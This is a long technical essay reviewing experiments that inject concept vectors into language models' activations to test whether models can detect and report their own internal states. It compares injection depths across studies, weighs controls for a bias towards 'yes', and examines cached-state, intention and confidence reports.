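Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed six models a blank grey image and asked what they saw and whether they had an injected thought. The table lists the depth at which each model did best.

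| Model | Study | Best depth for injection | Success there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | About 67% | About 20% detected and named |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 60% | 38% detected |
| Gemma 3 27B, with image | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 60% | 35% detected and named |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 66% | 7% detected and named |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 59% | 1% detected and named |
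| InternVL3.5-8B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 56% | 1% detected and named |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 50% | 10% detected and named |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 50% | 5% detected and named |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | About 30% for detection, 70–75% for naming | 54% detected, 14% named |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | About 25–30% | 32% detected, 13% named |

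Eight of the ten rows fall between 50% and 67%, but several of them are very weak evidence of a pattern. Qwen3.5-4B succeeded in 2 of 150 trials and InternVL3.5-8B in 1, so their "best" depths are nearly arbitrary. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also asked the models for the first word that came to mind under the same injections. Among the models that followed this instruction, only Gemma named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for the first word. The good evidence for a peak between 60% and 67% therefore comes from two models, Opus 4.1 and Gemma. The Gemma result, at least, seems solid, because two teams arrived at layer 37 with different prompts and different ways of scaling the injection. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also chose the layer using 50 concepts, and the success rate was still 33% on 100 others.

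The low peaks in Qwen3-235B and Llama are harder to interpret. Lederman and Mahowald averaged over several injection strengths and excluded garbled replies, and garbling was worst at layers 65 to 75 in Qwen and 50 to 60 in Llama. They also found that at many layers the injection made Qwen say "yes" as often to a question about another model's thoughts as to one about its own, so some of its high detection rates may reflect a bias towards "yes". Macar and colleagues tested the same Qwen model with different prompts and injected at layer 75, close to where Lederman and Mahowald found the best naming.

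The best layer for injection also depends on what the model is asked to detect. When Lindsey tested whether Opus 4.1 could tell if it had meant to say a word, injections worked best just over halfway through the model, and injecting at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect. Models therefore probably do not have a single layer at which they become able to notice their own states.

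### An injection that never stops

Lindsey's injection continues through the whole answer, so his experiment doesn't by itself isolate a same-token report after the first word. The pass that produces the first word can use the vector at its own position and the copies at every token since the line break before the question. If that word is "Yes", it is good evidence of internal access, since the model hasn't written anything about the thought yet. But the vector at any of those positions could have contributed to the report.

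Opus 4.1 also often begins with "I", whether it goes on to say "do detect" or "don't detect", so the decision may appear only in the second word. This matters little, because "I" doesn't indicate which answer will follow.

The model usually names the concept much later. In one successful reply, "constellations" is the fourteenth word. By then the model has received a new copy of the vector in every pass and has already written that it detects a thought. It may be naming the newest copy rather than the state that led it to say "yes".

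Some other experiments come closer to a same-token report. Macar and colleagues measured Gemma's gates and evidence carriers at the last token of the prompt. They also found that disabling the attention step of any single layer hardly affected detection. This suggests that the MLPs at that token mostly work on the copy of the vector injected there, although other attention layers could also have compensated for the disabled one. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues started injecting only at the opening tokens of the model's answer, and Gemma still detected 45% of the concepts. However, their format made the model describe the image before it reported on any thought. The cleanest test would inject at the last prompt token alone and score only the first word of the answer.

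Other researchers restrict the injection to earlier text. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) adds the vector only to the tokens of one sentence in some of its tests, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add it only to an earlier part of the conversation. Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the user's message in one experiment with Qwen. The model still detected injections about as well as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often. A model under constant injection tends to talk about the concept whatever it is asked, so it may name the concept correctly only because the vector is still making that word more likely.

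## Do injection results show access to the state or a side effect?

An injected vector carries a concept, but it also disturbs everything the later layers compute. This could make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including one about injected thoughts. The model could then correctly answer "yes" as a side effect of the injection, without detecting the concept.

### A general push towards "yes"

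To test whether injections bias Claude toward saying "yes", Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking it unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Claude didn't say "yes" more often.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues used a more sensitive measure on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 32 layers. They injected a concept into a single sentence, asked the model whether it had detected a thought there, and recorded the scores for "YES" and "NO" at the first token of the answer. These scores can shift a lot before the answer changes.

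Without an injection, "NO" led by 3.96 points. The strongest injection at the lowest layer moved the scores 3.19 points towards "YES", leaving "NO" ahead by 0.77 points. After adjusting for the model's starting preference, the researchers calculated a detection accuracy of 97.3%. But the same injection moved the scores by 3.22 points when they asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts differed by only 0.01 points on average, so the shift towards "YES" was no evidence that this model had noticed anything.

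The LessWrong post *Introspection or entropy?* makes a similar comparison for 14 open models. On average, injections moved answers to the detection question no further towards "YES" than answers to the factual questions, but the models differed widely. Answers to the detection question moved 4.14 points further than the factual ones in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 2.83 points less in one with 32 billion.

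According to the post, an injection makes a model less certain, which pulls the scores for "YES" and "NO" together. A firm "NO" then moves towards "YES", and a firm "YES" should move towards "NO". The researcher tested this with reversed questions, where the correct answer is "YES", such as whether the Earth is round. In several models, injections did push these answers towards "NO", which a general preference for "YES" can't explain. Other models behaved differently. In one Mistral model, for instance, the factual answers moved further towards "YES". But across individual questions, the starting preference predicted most of the shift.

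A count of answers, like the one in Lindsey's control, can miss such an effect. Suppose "yes" starts 10 points behind "no". If we consider only these two answers, a push of 4 points raises the probability of "yes" from about 0.005% to 0.25%, which is too small a change to notice in a few hundred trials. If "yes" starts 3 points behind, the same push raises it from about 5% to 73%. So the control rules out a push strong enough to overturn obvious facts, but a weaker one could still change the answer to a question the model is less sure about.

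However, an injection that only pulls the scores together can bring a model's answers to 50/50 at most, so it can't explain why Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect "garlic" in every trial. The averages in *Introspection or entropy?* are also a weak test of detection at any particular layer. One of the seven injection depths was the top of the stack, where the depth rule leaves no layer that could detect the injection. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* objected that the injection was still running when the model answered, which adds noise to the scores.

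Lederman and Mahowald looked for false "yes" answers in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They began with 20 plain questions and 750 injections for each. For each model, only one of the questions it normally answered "no" got many "yes" answers. Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits in 22.7% of trials, and Llama claimed that snakes have eyelids in 11.2%.

They then changed what the researcher claimed to do but kept most of the original setup, including the announcement that something would happen on half the trials. In one version, he could give the model the feeling of having hands. In another, Donald Trump might be injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen said it could feel hands 29% of the time and said yes about the cow in 16.3% of usable replies. Without an injection, it never said yes about the cow. The announcement and the injection together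 therefore produce many more false "yes" answers than the results from the plain questions suggest. Qwen still claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims.

The most informative control is the question about *another* model's thoughts. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" to this question as often as to the question about itself, so detection rates at those layers can't count as evidence of self-monitoring. The two rates differed most clearly for strong injections at layers 20 to 35, in the lower part of the stack.

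Lederman and Mahowald first took this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own states, but later lost confidence in that reading. The question about the other model had come in a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about its own thoughts in a similarly long prompt, its "yes" answers became rare too. When they shortened the prompt about the other model, "yes" answers rose sharply, though they often remained less common than for the question about Qwen itself. So at these layers, Qwen's answers still depend somewhat on which model the question is about, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the wording.

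### A question that "yes" can't answer

Hahami and colleagues used a different task to avoid this problem. They showed Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked for that sentence's number. They repeated this with the injection in each of the ten positions, so a preference for certain numbers couldn't raise the model's accuracy. With an injection at layer 2, the model picked the right sentence in up to 88% of trials, against 10% by chance. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, it identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model could evidently use information about where the injection was, even though its "YES" answers had been uninformative.

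Both abilities disappeared when the injection came higher up. From layer 11, the model did no better than chance at finding the sentence.

To find out why, the researchers traced an injection at layer 2 through the later layers, using five sentences instead of ten. In layer 3, all 32 attention heads increased their attention most to the right sentence. The answer took much longer to form, and when read with the logit lens it was correct 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Hahami and colleagues conclude that later injections fail partly because too few layers remain to turn the signal into an answer, and partly because the disturbance fades as it moves through the layers.

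That conclusion fits the depth rule, but their experiment doesn't isolate depth. They scaled every vector to the same length before multiplying it by the injection strength. Activations often grow towards the top of a model, as concept vectors do in Gemma, so the same injection may be much weaker there relative to the activations it is added to. They tried strengths up to 20 in the sentence task, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

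### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

A model might detect that something is wrong without any access to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that Qwen and Llama do this and then guess the concept.

The models' wrong guesses look like default answers. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, which may explain why it guesses "apple" so often. Llama gives it only 0.01%, so that explanation doesn't work for Llama.

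This argument is partly circular, because the grading ensured that wrong guesses would be unrelated to the injected concept. The grader, another language model, had instructions to accept any related concept, such as "cold" for "snow", so near misses counted as correct. The many guesses of "apple" are better evidence, because a model that could read the concept shouldn't fall back on the same word so often.

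Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the prewritten "Ok." in the model's first turn with the concept itself, for example "Bread." This helped naming more than detection at every layer. Qwen's correct naming rose most for injections at layer 35, from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its largest gain in detection was 11.4 percentage points. Without an injection, neither model claimed to detect a thought, even with the out-of-place word in its own turn. But a model that said "yes" after an injection could use the word to guess the name. So naming can draw on the text, though it may also draw on the injected state.

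Stopping the injection before the reply is a more direct test. When this was done in Qwen, the model mentioned the right concept less often, mainly for injections at layer 50 and above. The correct names at those layers must have come largely from the vector still acting on the reply. For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping made no significant difference. Apart from lucky guesses, the correct names there must have come from the injected prompt's keys and values, which were still in the cache.

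*Introspection or entropy?* tests whether models can identify an injected concept without asking them to name it. The researcher asked a model whether it had detected a thought about oceans, for example, and injected either "oceans" or a very different concept such as "masquerades". A model that can identify the concept should move further towards "YES" when the injected concept matches the one in the question. None of the 14 models did so to a statistically significant degree.

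In Gemma, some of the evidence carriers respond to the subject of an injection, but the gates respond in the same way to many different concepts. The answer "yes" may therefore indicate only that something is unusual, while other parts of the model represent the injected concept.

### What the timing of the words implies

If Qwen noticed and identified a concept in one step, correct and wrong names for the concept should appear at about the same point in its replies. Lederman and Mahowald measured this for strong injections at layers 20 to 35. Wrong names appeared after about 12 words. Correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. In many replies, the first token already showed whether the model claimed to detect a thought.

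When Qwen's "yes" reflects detection, the layers above the injection were enough to register a disturbance by the first token. Later tokens pass through the same number of layers, so extra depth can't explain why the correct names came late.

Later tokens bring new copies of the vector and more positions at which to process what is in the cache. Lederman and Mahowald think the repeated injection gradually overrides the default guess, "apple". Their own test makes this doubtful, because stopping the injection before the reply didn't significantly reduce mentions of the concept at these layers. But the two experiments used different ranges of injection strength, so the evidence is inconclusive.

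The model might also have inferred the concept from hints in its own text. If a reply has already drifted towards sailing and tides, "ocean" is a reasonable guess, but that guess would fail Lindsey's internality criterion. An experimenter could check for this by replacing the reply's opening words with neutral ones and letting the model continue. If the model no longer named the concept correctly, its earlier correct answers had depended on the text.

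Remaining depth probably doesn't explain the difference between 15 and 43 words either, because more than half of Qwen's layers lie above the injection in both cases.

### Strange activations or a strange prompt?

Odd text also produces unusual activations, so a model could detect an injection with the same machinery it uses to detect odd text, without any special ability to monitor its internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which they changed only the prompt, inserting sentences such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi".

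The researchers first gave the models two options, an injected thought or nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B chose "injected thought" in a fair share of the trials with a real injection, and rarely when nothing had happened. But they also chose it when the researchers had only changed the prompt, which was reasonable because neither option was correct in that case.

The better test added a third option, a manipulated prompt. Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance and chose "injected thought" too often. Gemma mostly chose "nothing". Qwen2.5-72B, which had hardly ever reported an injection when given two options, reported interference in at most 7.7% of the trials that contained any, and it didn't distinguish injections from manipulated prompts. Singh and colleagues tried many layers and strengths and reported each model's results at its best settings, so a poor choice of strength probably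 doesn't explain the poor performance.

A person could recognize the manipulated prompts just by reading them. A model that doesn't recognize them has misread the prompt or failed to follow the instructions, which is little evidence about its access to its own activations. The models may have been bad at choosing between three options.

The injection layer also matters. The best results for the Llama and Qwen models came from injections at layers 2 to 4, and Gemma's best result with two options came from layer 8. At layer 2, the model has done little more than look up the words, so nearly all its layers process the injection much as they would process different words. It would be surprising if a model could reliably distinguish an injection from a change in the words. The same applies to the sentence test on Llama 3.1 8B, which worked best at layers 0 to 5, where the model may have found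 the sentence that read strangely.

An injection two thirds of the way up through the layers is harder to mistake for text, because the lower layers have already processed the real words without it. Singh and colleagues tried Gemma's layers 32 and 40, but not layer 37, where two other teams got their best results. Lindsey reports that Claude models have some ability to distinguish earlier internal representations from text they have read. So the objection is strongest for injections near the bottom.

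### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Singh and colleagues also re-examined "biofeedback" experiments, which don't involve injection. Ji-An and colleagues gave a model sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", some of which described a moral wrong. They sorted the sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, then showed the model labeled examples and had it label new sentences. Models did better than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues interpreted as monitoring of internal activity.

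If the activations separate moral from immoral acts, a model can learn the labels from the sentences' meaning. To remove this clue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe that sorted the activations into groups. The groups still depended on the model's activations but no longer matched an obvious meaning, and the model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always choosing the larger group. When the groups instead came from the main direction in which the activations varied, a simple classifier that saw only the input embeddings did about as well as the model.

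They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. Each prompt contained a false alternative to a fact the model had learned, such as Rome instead of Paris as the capital of France. The model had to predict which of three levels described how strongly its activations favoured the learned fact. Llama 3 70B was right in 46% of cases and Gemma 3 27B in 48%. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of words such as "France" and "Rome" was right in 50% of cases for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

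These controls remove the evidence for introspection in the original experiments, but they provide little evidence against it. A probe trained on shuffled labels finds an arbitrary direction in the activations. The J-lens experiments suggest that models report mainly from a small, word-like part of their activations, so even a model with good access to some of its states would probably fail on an arbitrary direction.

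Injection has an advantage here, because the text alone doesn't reveal whether a researcher has changed the activations. Singh and colleagues accept this, but argue that injection results don't establish introspection in a strong sense. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review also reads its own hidden states, and nobody calls that introspection. They want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own processing, and they think only a study of the mechanism could provide it. That standard matters for Lindsey's fourth criterion, but a state can be reportable without meeting it.

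### Why would training produce this ability?

Little in training would obviously teach a model to introspect. In pretraining, it predicts text that people wrote, and "I" in that text refers to them. The model's activations contain no record of their thoughts. Later training rewards answers that people prefer or that are correct. Detecting errors in its reasoning might help a model, but it can often do that from the text it has written. Even if training did reward one kind of self-monitoring, such as judging uncertainty, we would have no reason to expect that ability to extend to detecting injected concepts.

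The circuit in Gemma and the training experiments with OLMo partly address this doubt, but they don't explain why training should produce such a circuit. Gemma's main gate is also active in ordinary text, so the circuit may be a general mechanism for saying "no" that an injection happens to disrupt. If so, an injection at layer 37 should also weaken Gemma's "no" to the question about the cow.

### Which findings about layers hold up?

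Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best when they were injected two thirds of the way up the model, but this doesn't hold for all large models. In *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a researcher injected "love" and "all caps" at layer 84 of 126 to match that depth. None of the 400 trials met Lindsey's conditions for success, and attempts at layers 70, 90 and 100 also failed. The concept didn't appear in the replies when the injection was weak, and strong injections turned the text into nonsense.

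Lederman and Mahowald had more success with the same model, but mainly around layer 30. At layer 70, their detection rate was 4.3%, the lowest of any layer they tested. Both studies found little in the upper layers, so they agree more than the title of the second suggests. The failed replication also used only two concepts and compressed model weights, which could have affected the result.

Llama 3.1 405B shows that the best layers for detecting and naming an injected concept don't always differ either. A safer claim is that injections near the top are harder to notice, since detection declined towards the top in Opus 4.1, Gemma, Qwen and Llama 3.1 405B. None of the objections undermines this claim, because it doesn't depend on what kind of noticing is involved. A layer has to lie above the injection to be affected by it, whether it responds to the concept, to a disturbance or as it would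 to strange text.

The claim that a particular layer gives a model access to its own states is much less secure. Qwen's layers 20 to 35 passed the controls for a general tendency to answer "yes", subject to the reservation about wording, but nobody has given the model the three-option test. Opus 4.1 passed Lindsey's control with unrelated questions, but its raw scores and its response to mismatched concepts are unknown. Commenters on *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* agree that the mismatch test on Claude would be decisive, and that only someone at Anthropic could run it.

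## Which states can be reported only at later tokens?

Most questions that people ask a model about its thinking concern something it has already done. "How sure were you?" refers to passes that have finished, so the model has to answer from a later position. For some states, a same-token report was never possible:

- Nobody had asked yet. While the model read that a user had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, "dangerous" was in its activations in a readable form, but a question about its reaction could only come afterwards.
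- Another word needed the output slot. At "ook", inside "crookedly", Sonnet 4.5 had "orange" in a reportable form but had to write "edly".
- The fact didn't exist until after the draw. In the pass that produces "Austin" or "Houston", no layer can read which of the two it will be. Anything that depends on the word, such as how likely the chosen answer is to be right, has to wait for the next pass.

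### What a later position adds

At a later position, the text already includes the question, and the model can use the next token to answer it. Attention can also combine information from many earlier positions. For example, one task required Llama 3.1 8B to identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a comparison that no layer could make before the second sentence arrived. The sampled word also becomes input to the first layer, so every layer can process it.

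*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that the vectors at earlier positions stay the same whatever tokens follow. A question asked after a text therefore can't change the states it asks about. It only affects what later positions retrieve, and if the model stored a state in an awkward form, the later layers have to convert it. A question asked before the text can affect what the model stores, as when a question about parts of speech made "adjective" appear in the lens while the model was reading.

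Even at later positions, lower layers can't access a state that formed higher up. If a state forms in layer 40, the depth rule prevents layers 1 to 40 from reading it for the rest of the conversation.

### Remembering or working it out again

Suppose a model reports that it was fairly sure of an answer. It may have read a state stored when it gave the answer, or it may have reread the question and answer and estimated only then how likely the answer is to be right. Both methods usually lead to the same report, because the original state came from the same text and the same weights, so an accurate report doesn't show which method the model used.

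To test whether a later report draws on a stored state or only on the text, researchers have to create a mismatch between the two. They can change the activations at an earlier position without changing the text, and see whether the report changes. They can also stop later positions from attending to the position where the state should be stored, or keep the text and rebuild the cache without the state.

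*MEMENTO* (2026) describes models that reason in blocks, write a short summary of each block, and then lose access to the block itself. The models compute the keys and values at the summary's tokens while the block is still visible, so these may contain information that the summary's words don't. When the researchers recomputed the cache from the prompt and the summaries alone, accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%, even though the text was identical in both conditions.

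Later tokens had therefore been using information that the words alone didn't convey. Some of the loss may have occurred because the models had learned to work with the original states and handled the recomputed ones badly. Using stored information to solve a problem is also easier than describing that information, so this result isn't yet evidence about self-report.

### A word placed in a sentence

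In one of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models read an ordinary sentence while he injected an unrelated concept, such as "bread", at the sentence's tokens. In some trials, the model had to say what word it was thinking about, and in others it had to repeat the sentence.

He used 50 pairs of sentences and words. To grade the first task, he gave another model the reply and a list of ten words and asked which word the reply was most closely related to, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. A copied sentence counted only if it matched exactly. All the models he tested scored well above chance at getting both tasks right for the same pair, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. In Opus 4.1, the best layer was again about two thirds of the way up.

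The injected word appears nowhere in the text, so a model that names it must have read the altered activations through attention. But this task is easier than noticing an injected thought, because the model only has to name a word, and injecting a vector for "bread" makes it more likely to say "bread" anyway.

It makes sense that the model can still copy the sentence, because an injection two thirds of the way up leaves the layers below it unchanged at those tokens, along with their cached keys and values. Attention heads in the lower layers can fetch the original words, and heads higher up can fetch "bread". Lindsey suggests this as one possible mechanism. Another is that both kinds of information lie in the same layers but in different directions.

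He also doesn't find the result particularly surprising, and he presents it as proof that the ability exists, without claiming it is general. The Opus models performed substantially worse when he removed "Answer immediately" from the prompt.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey then used the same setup to study whether models can tell what they intended to say. He asked the model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the answer himself, using a random word such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

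A forced word enters the network the same way as a sampled one, as a new token at the first layer. To notice that a word was forced, or that an unlikely word such as "Houston" was sampled by chance, a model would have to compare the word with what it had been about to produce, or with what it would produce now if it reread the sentence.

Lindsey tested which comparison Opus 4.1 makes by injecting the vector for "bread" at the sentence's tokens, before the forced answer. The model then often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Over 50 pairs of sentences and words, it disowned the answer significantly less often when he injected the matching concept within a certain range of layers.

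Injecting a random other word controlled for the disturbance itself. Lindsey also injected "bread" after the forced answer, at the tokens of the question about intent. That didn't reduce the disavowals, so the concept has to be present before the answer, and activating it only during the later question isn't enough.

A model that relied on the words alone would have denied intending "bread" as often as before, since the words were the same. The test is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.1 uses its earlier activations, but weaker evidence that it remembers an intention. Lindsey added the "bread" vector throughout the sentence, which changes how the model represents what it has read. When asked about its answer, the model might judge afresh whether "bread" fits the sentence, and the added vector would make it fit. Lindsey acknowledges a spectrum between recomputing an answer from the raw input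 and reading a stored intention. A researcher could narrow the possibilities by adding the vector only at the position directly before the forced word, where a plan to say "bread" should be.

The injection worked best slightly above the middle of the stack and had no effect two thirds of the way up. Lindsey thinks "concordance heads" might do the check. These are attention heads that compare the word in the answer with the one the model had been about to produce. If they lie between the middle and the two-thirds mark, the depth rule explains the difference, because a vector added above them can't reach them, even though the question comes many tokens later. But the vectors he took from different layers may also have differed in meaning, so the location of the heads is still a guess.

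### The same text with a different cache

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues designed an experiment in which the model can't detect an injected concept by reading its own words. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and wrote the whole first exchange in advance, including the model's reply. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while computing the cache for this exchange. Then they removed the vector, asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message, and started the reply with "The answer is". They recorded the probability that the next word would be "yes".

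The transcript is identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer has to come from the cached states. With the basic prompt, the probability of "yes" barely differed, at 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one.

It rose to 39.9% when the prompt included a document arguing that models can introspect, while the probability of a false "yes" rose only to 0.8%. The document explains how information travels through the layers and the cache, gives the argument about the enormous number of routes, and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

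The document was part of the message that received the injection, so the vector had many more tokens to act on. To check whether length explained the improvement, the researchers replaced the document with meaningless Latin filler of the same length, which helped only slightly. Texts about gardening and about the history of human introspection also helped much less than the document, so its content mattered with this question.

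It mattered much less when they asked a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". They scored each prompt by averaging the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers, so guessing gives 50%. The vague question scored 68% without any document and 84% with the Latin filler, the highest score among the 24 combinations of question and document.

Larger models reacted differently. Llama 3.3 70B's score on the original question fell from 75.2% without a document to 37.9% with the document about introspection, because it then said "yes" in 97% of the cases without an injection. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% with that document, but other documents worked about as well. A model's failure to report a stored state under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it can't read the state.

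### Where the signal appears and disappears

The researchers used the logit lens at the answer's position to find the layers where "yes" became likely. A difference between injected and normal runs appeared around layer 48 and was largest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. It dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

The injection started at layer 21, so under the depth rule every layer from 22 upwards could read some of it from the cache. The signal became visible about 26 layers later. Evidently, a state can be available to much of the stack and still not affect the answer until near the top, although the logit lens may have missed earlier signs.

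The researchers don't know why the signal weakens at the end. Post-training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, but they haven't tested whether this model has gates like Gemma's.

### Can the model tell what was injected?

A "yes" might reflect a general disturbance, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran several controls. Random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors. For questions with obvious answers, the probability changed by less than 0.2 points with the original wording. But for questions based on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed by up to 25.8 points, and with several prompts it changed more than for the question about the injection. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model being unsure how to answer.

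They also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. It had to answer with the concept's number in a list whose order they kept changing. A lingering "love" vector makes the word "love" more likely, but not the number next to it. To answer correctly, the model has to match the injected concept with its entry in the list.

The performance measure was mutual information, which indicates how much the model's choice reveals about the injected concept. Perfect identification of nine concepts would give 3.17 bits. The readings at layer 62 gave 0.61 bits with the basic prompt, 1.05 bits with the document about introspection and 1.66 bits with the best prompt. With the best prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

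Some of the successes are less impressive than they look. With the document about introspection, the model chose "programming" or "truth" about 75% of the time, whatever concept the researchers had injected, so it was bound to be right often when they had injected one of those. The figures also come from an intermediate layer, and identification got worse in the final layers, so the model's actual answers would contain less information about the injected concept.

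Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the model can report on the intervention and, to some extent, on its content. The injected concept persists in the cache, and later layers read it to answer the question. The model could produce these results without meeting Lindsey's fourth criterion, which is that it represent its earlier state as a state.

### An injection at a single token

The vector in that experiment covered a long stretch of text. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) injected a concept only at the last token of the prompt and trained DeepSeek-7B, a small open model, to report it. The injection was at layer 20, about two thirds of the way up the model.

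The training examples covered 40 concepts. After an injection, the correct reply was "I detect an injected thought about" followed by the concept. Without one, it was "I do not detect any injected thoughts." Training adjusted only the attention matrices, using an add-on with about 0.45% as many parameters as the model.

Before training, the model claimed to detect something in 3 of 240 trials with an injection and named the concept correctly in one. After training, he tested it on 20 concepts that it hadn't seen in the examples. At the lowest injection strength, it claimed a detection for 95% of them and correctly named 85%. At the highest strength, it correctly named 55%, and its replies often got stuck repeating "I detect". Across 60 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect anything.

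This is a later-token report even though the injection comes at the very end of the prompt. Both possible replies begin with "I", so the model's decision first appears in the second word, and a successful reply names the concept in the seventh. By then the vector is no longer added. The model can't infer the concept from the preceding words, "I detect an injected thought about", because they are the same for every concept. It must have kept the information in its cached states, either at the injected position or at later positions that had copied it.

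Unlike Lindsey's continuous injections, Fonseca Rivera's experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to read a state from a single earlier position.

The model may have learned to translate an unusual direction in its activations into a word, and he doesn't claim that it became aware of its thoughts. The lack of false alarms is also less informative than it seems, because a trial without an injection contains no concept, and the training set had only five different prompts. If the test used the same five, many of the 60 control trials were near-repeats.

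### Reported only when the question comes up

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar experiment without special training. The researchers told a Claude model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, then started its reply for it with a claim to have detected one. When no thought was injected, the model's most likely guess was "elephant".

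"Elephant" also ranked near the top of the J-lens at an earlier position, the comma after "If so" in the user's message, so the guess may have formed while the model was reading the question. An experiment tested whether such content affects the report by injecting a J-lens vector for another concept across the user's turn. The model named the new concept in most trials.

Injecting a vector for "lightning" made the word likely where the reply had to name the thought, but not earlier. If the vector simply pushed the model to say "lightning", we would expect the word to become likely elsewhere too. The model seems to have retrieved the concept from the user's turn only when its reply needed it.

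The researchers also split ordinary concept vectors into two parts and injected each separately. The J-space part, which the lens can express in words, produced nearly as many correct reports as pure J-lens vectors. The remainder produced few, even at several times the strength, and almost none when the researchers kept the concept out of the J-space in later layers. Asking a question later therefore doesn't make everything in the cache reportable.

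Because the claim of a detection is prewritten, the experiment tests whether the model can name a stored concept, not whether the model would have noticed it.

### How sure was the model?

These injected concepts are artificial, but models also form their own judgements that users ask about later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model states its confidence in an answer, mostly using Gemma 3 27B and general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset.

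The model first answered a question. The researchers then gave it a prompt containing the question, its answer and a line break, followed by instructions to choose a confidence level between "No chance" and "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence" and a colon. If the model computed its confidence only on request, it would do so after the instructions. If it computed its confidence automatically, the result might already be stored at the line break.

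To locate the judgement, the researchers built vectors for high and low confidence and added them at different positions and layers. The vectors changed the stated confidence most at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62 when added at the line break, and at layers 30 to 35 when added at the final colon. Adding them at the token right after the line break had no effect.

The order fits the depth rule, because the layers that read the judgement at the colon must be above the layer where it formed at the line break. The two peaks are only about ten layers apart, and more than twenty layers remain above the second, which is plenty for this report.

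### Was the judgement stored or made on request?

Kumaran and colleagues changed the stored state without changing the question or answer. They took the activation at the line break from a run where the model was unsure and put it into a run where it was confident. The stated confidence fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two runs with similar confidence didn't produce these shifts, so the effect didn't come merely from inserting an activation from a different answer. The swaps worked best at layer 26.

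The swap made a difference, so the model drew at least part of its confidence from the stored state instead of computing it entirely from the text when asked.

They also blocked attention from the final colon to the question and answer. This changed the first word of the confidence rating in about 10% of trials, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. But blocking the line break had no effect either. The information could have travelled through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions in between.

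So they repeated the test with a much shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Now blocking the line break changed the number in about 21% of trials, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed it in about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. This suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence isn't computed from scratch at the colon and that stored confidence is the main mechanism. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain. Even with the short prompt, the stated confidence stayed the same in nearly four fifths of trials when the colon couldn't attend to the line break, so other routes must carry much of the information. Tokens between the line break and the colon could also attend to the question and answer, and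 confidence could be computed again there. The swap is better evidence for a stored judgement, but it doesn't show how much of the stated confidence comes from that judgement.

The judgement may also be less spontaneous than it seems. The prompt began with a statement that the model would be shown a question and an answer it had given before. At the line break, the model had not yet processed the request for a confidence rating, but this opening gave it some basis for predicting a request to assess the answer.

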